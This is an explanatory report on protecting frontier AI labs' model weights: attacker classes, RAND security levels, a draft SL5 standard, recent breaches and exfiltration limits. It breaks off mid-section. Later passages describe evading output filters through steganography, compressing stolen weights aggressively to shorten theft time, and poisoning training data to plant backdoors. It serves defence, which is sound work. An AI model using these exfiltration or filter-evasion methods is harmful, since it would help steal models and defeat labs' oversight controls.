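# Securing frontier AI labs and their model weights against theft, tampering and AI-found exploits

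## What is a frontier AI lab protecting, and from whom?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Securing such a lab means keeping outsiders and disloyal insiders from stealing its models, altering them, or disabling the machines they run on. Most of the work is ordinary computer security, such as managing passwords, updating software and vetting staff. It is harder than at most companies because the lab's most valuable possession is a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original, and because the people who want that file may include foreign intelligence services that can spend years trying to get it.

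Much of the thinking on this problem builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 people from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and asked what it would take to stop different kinds of attackers from stealing a trained model.

### The assets

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A computer answers a question by running it through a long series of calculations that use these numbers, and the surrounding program can do nothing useful without them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

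Besides its model weights, a lab is protecting its algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may be a new network design, a better way of cleaning training data, or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others can be explained in a few sentences of conversation. Both kinds are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a rival who obtains the latest methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

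Source code, the human-readable text of the lab's programs, implements many of those insights. It can also help attackers search the lab's systems for flaws. RAND points out that labs have less exclusive control over training data, because they scrape much of it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers. This doesn't apply to examples written by a lab's own staff or drawn from users' conversations.

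A lab also needs to protect its computing power, which is worth money and can be stolen without removing any chips from a data centre. Criminals already steal computing time by hijacking other people's paid access to AI models, a practice called LLMjacking. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites Google's incident responders, who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims. Those victims were businesses that use AI models, in fields such as finance and retail, and a lab has far more computing power to lose than they do.

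### Why weights are unusual

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a huge amount of data and the research staff's expertise, and the weights are the product of all three. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. A thief who takes the weights pays none of this, but still needs computers to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

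A lab cannot keep a model's weights offline while the model is in use, because the weights must be in the memory of the machines that answer customers' requests. A popular service needs a great many of these machines, and each one holds a copy. RAND treats this need for constant online availability as a serious constraint on how far a lab can isolate its models.

The lab has some advantages in protecting its weights. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so moving them out is slower and more conspicuous than moving a document. And although many employees and customers use the model, very few need to read the full weights. Most only need to send questions and get answers, which the lab can allow without giving them the weights.

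A lab cannot undo the theft of its model weights. It can change a stolen password or cancel a stolen access key, but copied weights keep working for whoever has them. The lab cannot monitor how the copy is used or ban people who abuse it, and whoever has the copy can retrain the model to drop the refusals the lab built into it.

Weights may not be the most valuable thing a lab has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are in certain respects more valuable than any single model, since a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. But using the method takes chips, data and engineers, so weights are more useful to a thief who could not train a frontier model, while a well-equipped rival may prefer the methods. Insights are also much harder to protect. Experts at a workshop for the study said that some of the most important ones could leak through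 an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Someone who studies stolen weights can also work out some of the innovations that went into them.

### What security means here

Security specialists divide their aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see or copy something, and a lab loses it when an outsider copies the weights. Integrity means that nobody has altered something without permission. A lab would lose it if someone slipped doctored examples into the training data and so gave the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later. Availability means that a system works when its owners need it, and a lab loses it when an attacker knocks out a computing cluster during a training run.

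An intrusion can damage one of these and leave the others intact. In July 2026 an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and share AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and to several credentials (the passwords and keys that prove a user's or program's identity), but no evidence of tampering with the public models. The attack breached confidentiality but apparently not integrity. However, stolen credentials can let an attacker tamper with systems later, so integrity also depends on how quickly the company cancels them.

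A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or procedure that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the product's maker has no fix yet, usually because it does not know about the flaw. Attackers prize zero-days because updating software promptly does not protect against them.

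To steal data, an attacker must get into a protected system and then move the data out. Moving data out without permission is called exfiltration. The attack surface is all the points at which someone could try to get in. A frontier lab's attack surface is very wide. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to go after weights includes unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribed employees and armed break-ins. One way to limit the damage from an attack at any single point is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Labs use sandboxes to run untrusted code and to test their own models.

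### Five classes of attacker

A lab cannot decide how much protection is enough until it specifies which attackers it wants to stop. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the attacker's people, time, money and prior access.

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Existing tools and access | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One generally capable person, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
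| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One generally capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access to the target | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or access to the target already | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
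| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the leading states care about most |

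The numbers are rough equivalents, and each class includes everything the classes before it can do. The classes describe operations rather than organisations. An intelligence agency might mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how badly it wants what each one has. OC3 includes a lone employee alongside criminal syndicates because someone who already has a badge and a login can skip months of work that an outside group would have to do.

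The budget column probably overstates the cost of an attack for states. RAND warns that a government that already has a stock of exploits and a network of compromised machines pays little extra to use them again. Some states spend heavily on cyber operations. In 2020 the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to them, and estimates of North Korea's spending run from $400 million to $800 million. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do but much less about OC4 and OC5, so the estimates are least certain for the classes whose attacks would have the greatest consequences. RAND also defines five grades of protection, SL1 to SL5, each designed to withstand the attacker class of the same number.

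### Why a more capable model needs more protection

Advocates of stronger lab security generally hold that labs need more protection as their models become more capable. This argument has three premises, some stronger than others.

A more capable model is worth more to a thief because it can do more paid work and would cost more to build from scratch. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives a military precedent, the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the fighter's intellectual property alone, and China stole many of its designs. But some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody has much reason to steal a model only slightly better than a free one. The thief gains only the stolen model's lead over what he could get legally, and that lead shrinks as others catch up.

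A more capable model can also do more harm once its safeguards are gone. A model that knows little about computer intrusion is not much use to a hacker, even without refusals. But if a model can find and exploit flaws on its own, its refusals and monitoring help prevent misuse, and theft removes them. This premise seems the hardest to deny in principle, but it is difficult to apply to a particular model. RAND called the assessment of large-scale risks from models a nascent field.

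The remaining premise is that valuable and dangerous models draw stronger attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government, concludes that advanced AI systems are becoming more attractive targets and that labs face threats from states that no single company can meet alone. This conclusion rests on expert judgement rather than a count of attacks. Some of the writers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs, and they disclose that the firm could profit from their recommendations. But the reasoning does not depend on their word. Even the strongest states mount OC5 operations only rarely and must choose their targets, so a lab can become a higher-priority target by training a better model, even if no state becomes more skilled.

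If the premises hold, security that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's. Even then, whether a lab needs protection against OC5 today depends on how dangerous its models are, how long their lead will last, what the protection would cost, and how much it would slow research. But the strongest protections take years to build, so a lab that starts only when a top-priority operation is under way will be too late.

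### The record so far

The best-known losses of weights were leaks by people who already had them. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days a copy was circulating online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that someone at one of its early customers had leaked a model. RAND counts these as at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled. They are little evidence of how well a lab's own systems resist a break-in, because both companies had already shared the weights with outsiders.

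There is very little public evidence of theft in the stricter sense. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international panel of experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and around 1 October 2026 Reuters still reported few known cases. Such thefts were already known to be possible. In 2024, researchers from the security company Wiz broke into three platforms that host AI models for other companies, to test their security. They reached customers' private models, datasets and code on all three, then reported the flaws so that the platforms could fix them (TechTarget, *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers*, 2024).

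Fireworks AI runs and adapts openly available models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, it reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company revised that account to say that the intruder had reached stored keys, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. A second break-in had occurred on 24 October, through an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the second break-in involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

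This is probably the closest publicly reported case to a criminal theft of private weights, but it differs considerably from the theft of a frontier model. The weights were unfinished and belonged to customers of a hosting company. Since Fireworks specialises in open models, many of these weights may have started from ones that anyone could download. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the intruder copied the weights or only had access to them. Fireworks links the October activity to a financially motivated group that resells stolen access to AI models, so the weights may not have been the target.

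The key theft, a loss of confidentiality at one company, led to a loss of integrity at another. Cursor, which makes programming tools, told its users that a key it had issued to Fireworks opened a store of Cursor's data. Credentials in that store led to a tampered software extension, which Cursor's systems served to users for about 11 hours.

This short list should give a lab little comfort, because the thefts that matter most are the least likely to appear on it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most persistent and capable groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government that obtained a rival's model would also have good reason to use it secretly.

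Companies that discover a break-in do not always announce it. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* reports that OpenAI told its employees, but not the public, about a 2023 intrusion into an internal forum. Early statements can also be honest but wrong. Fireworks' report of no evidence reflected what its investigators had found by then, and a month later they had found more.

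The lack of reports is still reasonable evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model and released it. A criminal who wanted to sell a frontier model, or an activist who wanted to publish one, would have to show it to other people, and word would probably get out, as it did with LLaMA. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen one and kept it to itself.

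## What would it take to withstand each kind of attacker?

A lab has to defend every route to its weights at once, because strong protection on one route doesn't protect the others. RAND gives the example of a lab with otherwise thorough security that keeps a second, less protected copy of the weights, which a thief can take instead. RAND's researchers therefore began with a list of possible attacks and used it to work out what a lab would need at each level of protection.

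### How RAND built its levels

The list has 38 attacks in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code on the lab's machines, misusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing that system, for example through a configuration mistake. One covers attacks specific to AI, such as extracting a model through repeated queries. The other four are unusual access to data or networks (such as picking up the radio signals that computers give off), physical entry, tampering through suppliers, and exploiting people through bribery, extortion or spies who apply for jobs.

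The researchers listed an attack if they found evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. Outsiders cannot check the few entries that rest on those experts' word. Fourteen of the 32 experts were senior staff at frontier AI companies.

The experts then estimated how feasible each attack is for each of the five attacker classes, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is the rough chance that a single operation by that class would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the scores reflect the researchers' sense of where opinion centred rather than true averages.

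Each defence belongs to the lowest security level whose matching attacker class scores above 1 for the attack in question. If the experts gave amateurs and lone professionals (OC1 and OC2) a 1 for some attack but gave criminal syndicates (OC3) a 2, the defence against it would go into SL3. Eight of the 38 attacks score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them. The researchers then revised each level in several rounds with the experts, partly to add overlapping layers so that one failed defence does not expose the weights.

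RAND's benchmark for each level is an example set of minimum measures. RAND did not intend the benchmarks as a standard for labs to certify themselves against, and a lab might reach the same protection by somewhat different means.

### What each level adds

Each level includes everything in the levels before it.

| Level | Attacker it answers | Main additions | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
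| SL1 | OC1, amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates, limited permissions, commercial cloud data centres | No set number |
| SL2 | OC2, professional opportunists | Weights on servers only, hardware login keys, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews | No set number |
| SL3 | OC3, criminal syndicates and insiders | A narrow software interface to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, mock attacks by an elite outside team | Two |
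| SL4 | OC4, standard state operations | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, integrity tests for employees | Four |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority state operations | Storage with no outside network connection, supervised access for everyone, suppliers of extreme reliability, personal protection for key staff | Eight |

SL1 is roughly the security a company gets by using modern cloud services with their security features turned on. RAND advises a lab at this stage to buy standard products, because security tools it designs itself are more likely to add flaws than remove them. SL1 stops little beyond hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks.

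At SL2, a lab applies good industry practice across the whole organisation. An attacker with a few weeks will look for a forgotten server or an employee with a weak password, so the priority is to leave no gaps. The lab also gathers all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems. Many later controls depend on this, since a lab cannot guard copies it has lost track of. SL2 does not cover the threat from disloyal employees, although they are among the biggest risks to a lab at this level.

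At SL3 the lab assumes the attacker already has an unknown advantage, such as an employee's login or a zero-day. It gives fewer people access to the weights, and provides them with an interface that lets them work with the model without copying it. These measures also help against outsiders, because a hacker who takes over an employee's laptop has the same access as the employee. The lab also checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

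SL4 is meant to withstand OC4 operations, which the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year and so don't have to reserve for a few exceptional targets. At the most critical points, the lab enforces its limits with dedicated devices instead of relying on software or general-purpose hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up data centres. It protects weights in use with confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected area of a chip, hidden from the rest of the machine. The security team includes people with experience of intelligence agencies, looks for zero-days itself, and has the authority to refuse other departments' requests for exceptions. SL4 reduces productivity and convenience far more than the levels below it.

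RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" the matching attacks, or most of them, but SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most. In 2024, RAND concluded that no lab could yet reach SL5. Some of the measures still needed development, and a lab would probably need help from national security agencies.

Under the SL5 benchmark, a lab keeps its weights on a completely isolated network except when it is using them to serve customers. RAND did not have a ready way to run a public service at SL5 and recommended developing devices similar to hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes that hold cryptographic keys and use them without releasing them.

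### From a benchmark to a standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's top security level into detailed requirements. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026. It was written by members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but this does not imply that either endorses the whole text.

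The draft assumes an adversary that meets RAND's definition of OC5. It is intended mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a lab would earn more from running its models internally than from selling access to them. If so, cutting the models off from the internet would cost the lab less than it would cost a company that depends on public subscriptions.

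RAND's 2024 benchmarks concern theft of model weights. The draft also covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, data that an attacker could poison, and model outputs that a rival could learn from. It aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. It treats a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider but leaves measures specific to that threat for later versions.

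The requirements are written as an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the catalogue's text unchanged and specifies details left to each organisation. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions, which each organisation chooses. The overlay requires labs to focus on operations involving protected models and their encryption keys, and one of the two approvers for any operation on weights to be from the most heavily vetted group of staff. Many high-security organisations already use the catalogue, so they can see at once what SL5 would add.

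The draft overlay is also incomplete by design, so a lab that met all its requirements would still not reach SL5. Version 0.1 contains only measures that take years to prepare, and the full version will build on the Defense Department's existing requirements for classified cloud systems.

The design centres on a private network that can link several buildings but has no connection to the internet. The network contains "weight enclaves", more isolated areas that hold the protected models and the machines that need direct access to the weights. Researchers work in the part of the network outside the enclaves, where they can try out new code on confined machines. Code enters an enclave only after it has been tested and cryptographically signed. The signature lets the machines confirm that nobody has changed the code since. Each enclave sits in a single facility, and hardware at its boundary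 limits how fast data can leave.

The draft spreads its requirements across ten of the catalogue's control families.

| Control family | Examples of what the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Access control | Two approvers for operations on protected models; a quarantine area for all outside data |
| Configuration management | Only pre-approved software inside weight enclaves, and no interactive coding there |
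| Identification and authentication | AI chips that prove their identity to each other before exchanging data |
| Physical and environmental protection | Entry chambers with interlocking doors; two vetted people present at all times |
| Program management | An insider-threat team, with closer monitoring of people who have more access |
| Personnel security | Five tiers of vetting, with a fresh check every 13 to 18 months |
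| System and services acquisition | Security features written into chip contracts; shielded equipment racks |
| Supply chain risk management | Continuous assessment of suppliers; inspection of parts for tampering and counterfeits |
| System and communications protection | No external connections; two encryption devices from different makers on each link between sites |
| System and information integrity | AI chips that run only signed code; treatment of poisoned data as malicious software |

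### Why the work has to start years ahead

The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough only if the parts that take longest are already in place.

The draft's building requirements borrow from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where staff handle its most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and no wireless device may enter. Builders must also shield against stray radio signals, which a well-equipped spy can use to learn what a computer is doing. The racks that hold protected models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. A lab would struggle to add all this to a data centre already in operation.

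Chips take even more planning, since a lab does not usually make its own. The draft requires accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, to keep their memory closed to their host computer, even if an attacker controls that computer. Current products do not fully provide this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the host's main processor for their memory isolation, and that manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Such features must go into the design before production begins, so a lab that asks for them when the chips are already on sale must wait for a later generation.

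Staff vetting is also slow, because a lab must put enough people through detailed checks to cover every shift. The most trusted employees would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, sit through interviews and give references, whom the lab would also interview. They would accept restrictions on their work after leaving. Only these employees could enter the protected areas without an escort, and always in pairs. A private employer also cannot search all the records open to a government investigator. The draft describes its scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but does not settle whether that would be enough against OC5 or whether governments would have to take part.

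### Training across several sites

The draft's strictest rule may conflict with the way labs now train models. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, describes how companies train one model across several data centres because a single site cannot always supply enough power and cooling. Microsoft connects distant sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can work on a model almost in real time. During such training, the sites must keep exchanging large updates to the model.

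The SL5 draft prohibits direct network connections between weight enclaves at different sites and requires any transfer above an enclave's outgoing data limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across sites infeasible. They speculate that each site could instead run reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) separately and combine the results once a day, using storage devices that staff carry between sites. It is unknown whether this would produce a competitive model.

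Their rule depends on a judgement about whether a long-distance link can be secure against the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and they have asked other experts to challenge that judgement. If such links prove safe enough, the rule could be relaxed. Otherwise, a lab aiming for SL5 would have to fit its largest training runs into one place or find a training method that needs much less communication between sites. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that attackers could intercept traffic between sites, but they do not propose a ban.

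Screening outside data is just as unsettled. Training data from the web may contain examples that plant a backdoor, so the draft requires a lab to quarantine all outside data until it passes screening. No known detector is reliable against a sophisticated attacker, so the draft also requires labs to invest in research to develop one. Other questions on its list are more practical, including how to vet foreign employees, how far state privacy laws in California and Illinois permit close monitoring, and whether anyone should trust a facility that its own security chief has accredited.

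### A data centre for finished models

Running a finished model, called inference, gives security designers much more freedom. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run inference. Their designers would start with the few functions such a facility needs and leave out everything else, down to individual circuits.

Their design divides the facility into separate realms, so that an intruder in one does not automatically reach the others. Data diodes, hardware links that physically carry data in only one direction, connect parts of the system without opening a path back. Diodes alone cannot seal the building, because answers still have to leave it. For exchanges between realms, the design relies on formally verified protocols. Engineers have proved mathematically that the rules of exchange have certain properties, but these proofs cover only what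 their assumptions include.

In the slide deck *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a RAND researcher and a consultant consider how to protect an AI data centre from a state attacker (Comer and Young, 2026). They start with the losses that the owner must prevent, then remove every unnecessary step and feature. Their design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, tight limits on what enters the building, and very few people on site. It would be available only intermittently, and users would have to tolerate delays. They also conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential.

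A lab can run a finished model under these limits because the work changes little. The software can stay the same for long periods, requests and answers are small, and most users never need to enter the building or see the weights. Researchers, by contrast, write new code every day, inspect models' internals, and bring in large amounts of outside data. Training also depends on checkpoints, saved copies of the unfinished model that let a run resume after a failure. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in a very large data centre can fail every day or even every hour. A lab therefore cannot do without checkpoints, but each one is also a portable copy of the model that someone could steal.

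Research also produces algorithmic insights, which a rival may want more than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate set of five protection levels for these insights, based mainly on compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete method. At the top two levels, a lab might need isolated facilities, intensive vetting and separate supply chains for different areas of work. A research group, whose members learn from each other, is much harder to compartmentalise than a team that operates a finished system.

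Inference is easier to secure only if the lab gives up open access. Neither the RAND facility nor the SL5 Task Force's network could, as designed, host a public chatbot, which accepts requests from strangers. RAND recommends its facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Labs that followed these designs could give their most dangerous models SL5 protection, but only by keeping them off the open internet. The versions they sell to the public would either need another arrangement or have weaker security.

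RAND's 2026 publication says that such facilities can be built today with proven technologies, although in 2024 RAND thought SL5 was out of reach. The two positions are compatible because the 2024 conclusion was about defending internet-connected systems with off-the-shelf products, and the newer design uses neither. RAND still calls for detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so its confidence is based on the track records of the separate technologies rather than on a working facility.

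### Where existing standards fall short

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines how widely used security standards, including NIST's catalogue and the international standard ISO 27001, would apply to a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It concludes that the standards work well in the settings they were designed for but do not fit AI training.

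Much of the mismatch comes from where data flows. An ordinary data centre exchanges a lot of data with the outside world, and its defenders inspect that traffic where it enters and leaves. In a training cluster, the heaviest traffic runs between thousands of chips inside the building, too fast for ordinary inspection tools to check. The Foundation for American Innovation also finds too little guidance on protecting checkpoints, and notes that standards outside classified work seldom cover stray signals adequately. Because few companies make the key AI hardware, buyers have little power to demand changes. Stopping a cluster to investigate a suspected intrusion also wastes expensive computing time.

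The cluster's control systems are another weak point. Each server contains a small separate computer that lets administrators restart, update and repair it remotely, even when its operating system is not running. An intruder who takes over these computers may be able to spread through the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages hardware, among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Malicious firmware can survive a full reinstall of the operating system and even a disk replacement.

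Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and conclude that AI data centres have no established standards, guidelines or best practices. Their draft, SP 800-239, is meant to prepare for such guidelines. NIST published it in July 2026 and took public comments until 25 September. It covers the computing environment and leaves to a separate effort the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff, which include several of the things that take longest to prepare.

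The Foundation's analysis recommends overlays on existing catalogues, the form the SL5 Task Force chose. Until something like this is complete and widely accepted, labs must either treat their clusters as ordinary data centres or invent their own controls, and outsiders have no common standard for comparing labs' security.

### Cost and time

Published figures for time are more definite than those for money. RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level and that some SL5 measures may take years. Thiergart and colleagues set a date but do not estimate what their requirements would cost. A buyer could estimate the cost of shielding or guards fairly well, but slower research may be the larger expense and is much harder to measure.

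These measures would slow work down. Researchers could not edit and run code interactively next to the weights, sensitive operations would have to wait until two approvers were available, and false alarms in data screening would hold up harmless files. RAND's experts gave widely differing estimates of the measures' costs and benefits. Some insisted that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with authorised access falls sharply, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a low number was unnecessary or unworkable. A better interface would reduce the conflict, because people who can do their work through it do not need the weights themselves.

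RAND generally advises a lab to complete one level before spending heavily on the next. But a lab that must climb several levels within a few years should start measures with long lead times, such as a new building or chip design, while still working on lower levels. Starting these early also keeps SL5 an option, even if the lab later decides it does not need it.

The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 Task Force, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that labs will probably automate AI research before they reach it. The Task Force exists to promote SL5, so it may overstate the urgency, but the dates in its draft standard support the concern. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and sets a target of 2028 or 2029 for SL5. Even if both schedules hold, the protection might arrive no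 earlier than the systems it is meant to protect.

### How much rests on judgement

Nobody has publicly tested an SL5 facility against the kind of attack it is supposed to withstand. Such a test would be hard to arrange because an OC5 operation involves secret methods and years of preparation. A lab can hire a team to attack its systems, as RAND recommends from SL2 upward. The team could find flaws, but if it failed to break in, that would be only weak evidence that a major intelligence agency would fail too.

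RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 waste a great deal of money and research time if the first group is right, and provide much less security than their names suggest if the second is. The experts strongly agreed, however, that labs need sound basic infrastructure and that confidential computing is a promising next step.

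The SL5 draft borrows many of its rules from the protection of classified information. Government agencies have decades of experience with such rules, but their record is an imperfect check on whether the rules work. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Those breaches don't prove the rules worthless, because nobody knows how many other attacks the same rules stopped.

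RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some scores might change substantially. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI now lowers the barrier to entry for attackers and speeds up the development of zero-day attacks. If AI gives criminal groups a realistic chance of carrying out an attack that only states could manage in 2024, then under RAND's rule the defence against it would move from SL4 to SL3.

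## How could weights be carried out, and what would stop it?

To steal a model, an intruder who has broken into a lab's systems still has to reach a machine that holds the weights in readable form, copy them, and move a very large file out without being stopped. So a lab that fails to keep intruders out can still prevent a theft, or slow it enough to notice it.

### Where the weights are readable

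A lab can encrypt weights on a disk or while they cross a network, but in practice a machine has to decrypt them to train or run the model. A thief can therefore read the weights wherever they are in use, and in any stored copy whose key the thief can get.

During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of accelerators and change constantly. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes this stage as less exposed than later ones because a lab trains on a few clusters that it manages closely. The checkpoints saved along the way do not change, and the lab can encrypt them and its backups, but the keys then become as valuable as the files. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who has copied an encrypted backup needs only a small key from the lab to decrypt it.

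Serving customers exposes the weights for the longest time. When a server starts, it copies the weights from main memory into the accelerator's memory, where they stay unencrypted for as long as the service runs. The lab often rents these machines from a cloud company. Unless the lab adds special protection, the software that manages the rented machine can read the weights, and so can anyone who takes control of that software.

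Weights can also get out through researchers' access to them. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a developer, or someone using a developer's login, sending a whole checkpoint to outside storage. They also describe a training job on a shared cluster that mistakenly saves weights in a folder every user can open, which makes them easier for an attacker to steal later.

### Using the file's size against the thief

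A lab can cap the amount of data that leaves the building, which specialists call egress limiting. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (its individual weights), each stored as a 16-bit number. The file takes up 2 terabytes. If the lab caps outgoing data at 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need at least 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, to send the file out. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, report that the company uses this kind of limit.

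The cap has to apply to the whole facility. If 10,000 servers could each send 1 megabyte per second, an attacker who controlled them all could send a different piece of the file from each and finish in 200 seconds. No security team can respond that fast, but a theft that takes weeks gives the team time to find and stop it. If it takes years, the model may be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it.

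A total cap stops working when the lab runs a popular public service. At about 4 bytes per token, a service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out 4 terabytes of text, twice the size of the file in the example. Any cap low enough to keep the weights from leaving would also shut down the service. The isolated networks and one-way links designed for SL5 avoid this problem only because they don't allow open public access.

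A lab has to allow more outgoing data if its models send users pictures and sound as well as text, which makes weight theft harder to prevent. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that a user who receives ten pages of text and one image a day needs about 50 times as much data as a user who receives only the text. They suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from those that send out media, so that the lab can limit the language model's servers to the amount of data needed for text. They also cite a 2024 proposal by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to compress the model's answers, which would let the lab lower the limit further.

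Inspecting the traffic also helps. A simple filter can block messages that contain long strings of numbers, and a more advanced one can flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. But a capable attacker can hide data inside ordinary-looking answers (steganography), and Rinberg and colleagues expect such an attacker to get past both filters.

### What compression does to the wait

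Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by storing each weight less precisely. The compressed model still has to answer quickly, which limits how much they can compress it. Brown and colleagues observed that a thief doesn't have this constraint, and can compress the weights much more, unpack them slowly after the theft, and then retrain the model to repair the damage.

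To test this, they divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical patterns. They then decompressed the model and repaired it with further training on public text. Their main experiment used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and repaired it with 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount in its original training. A model with random weights that received the same repair training scored no better than guessing, so the compressed file must have preserved most of the repaired model's knowledge.

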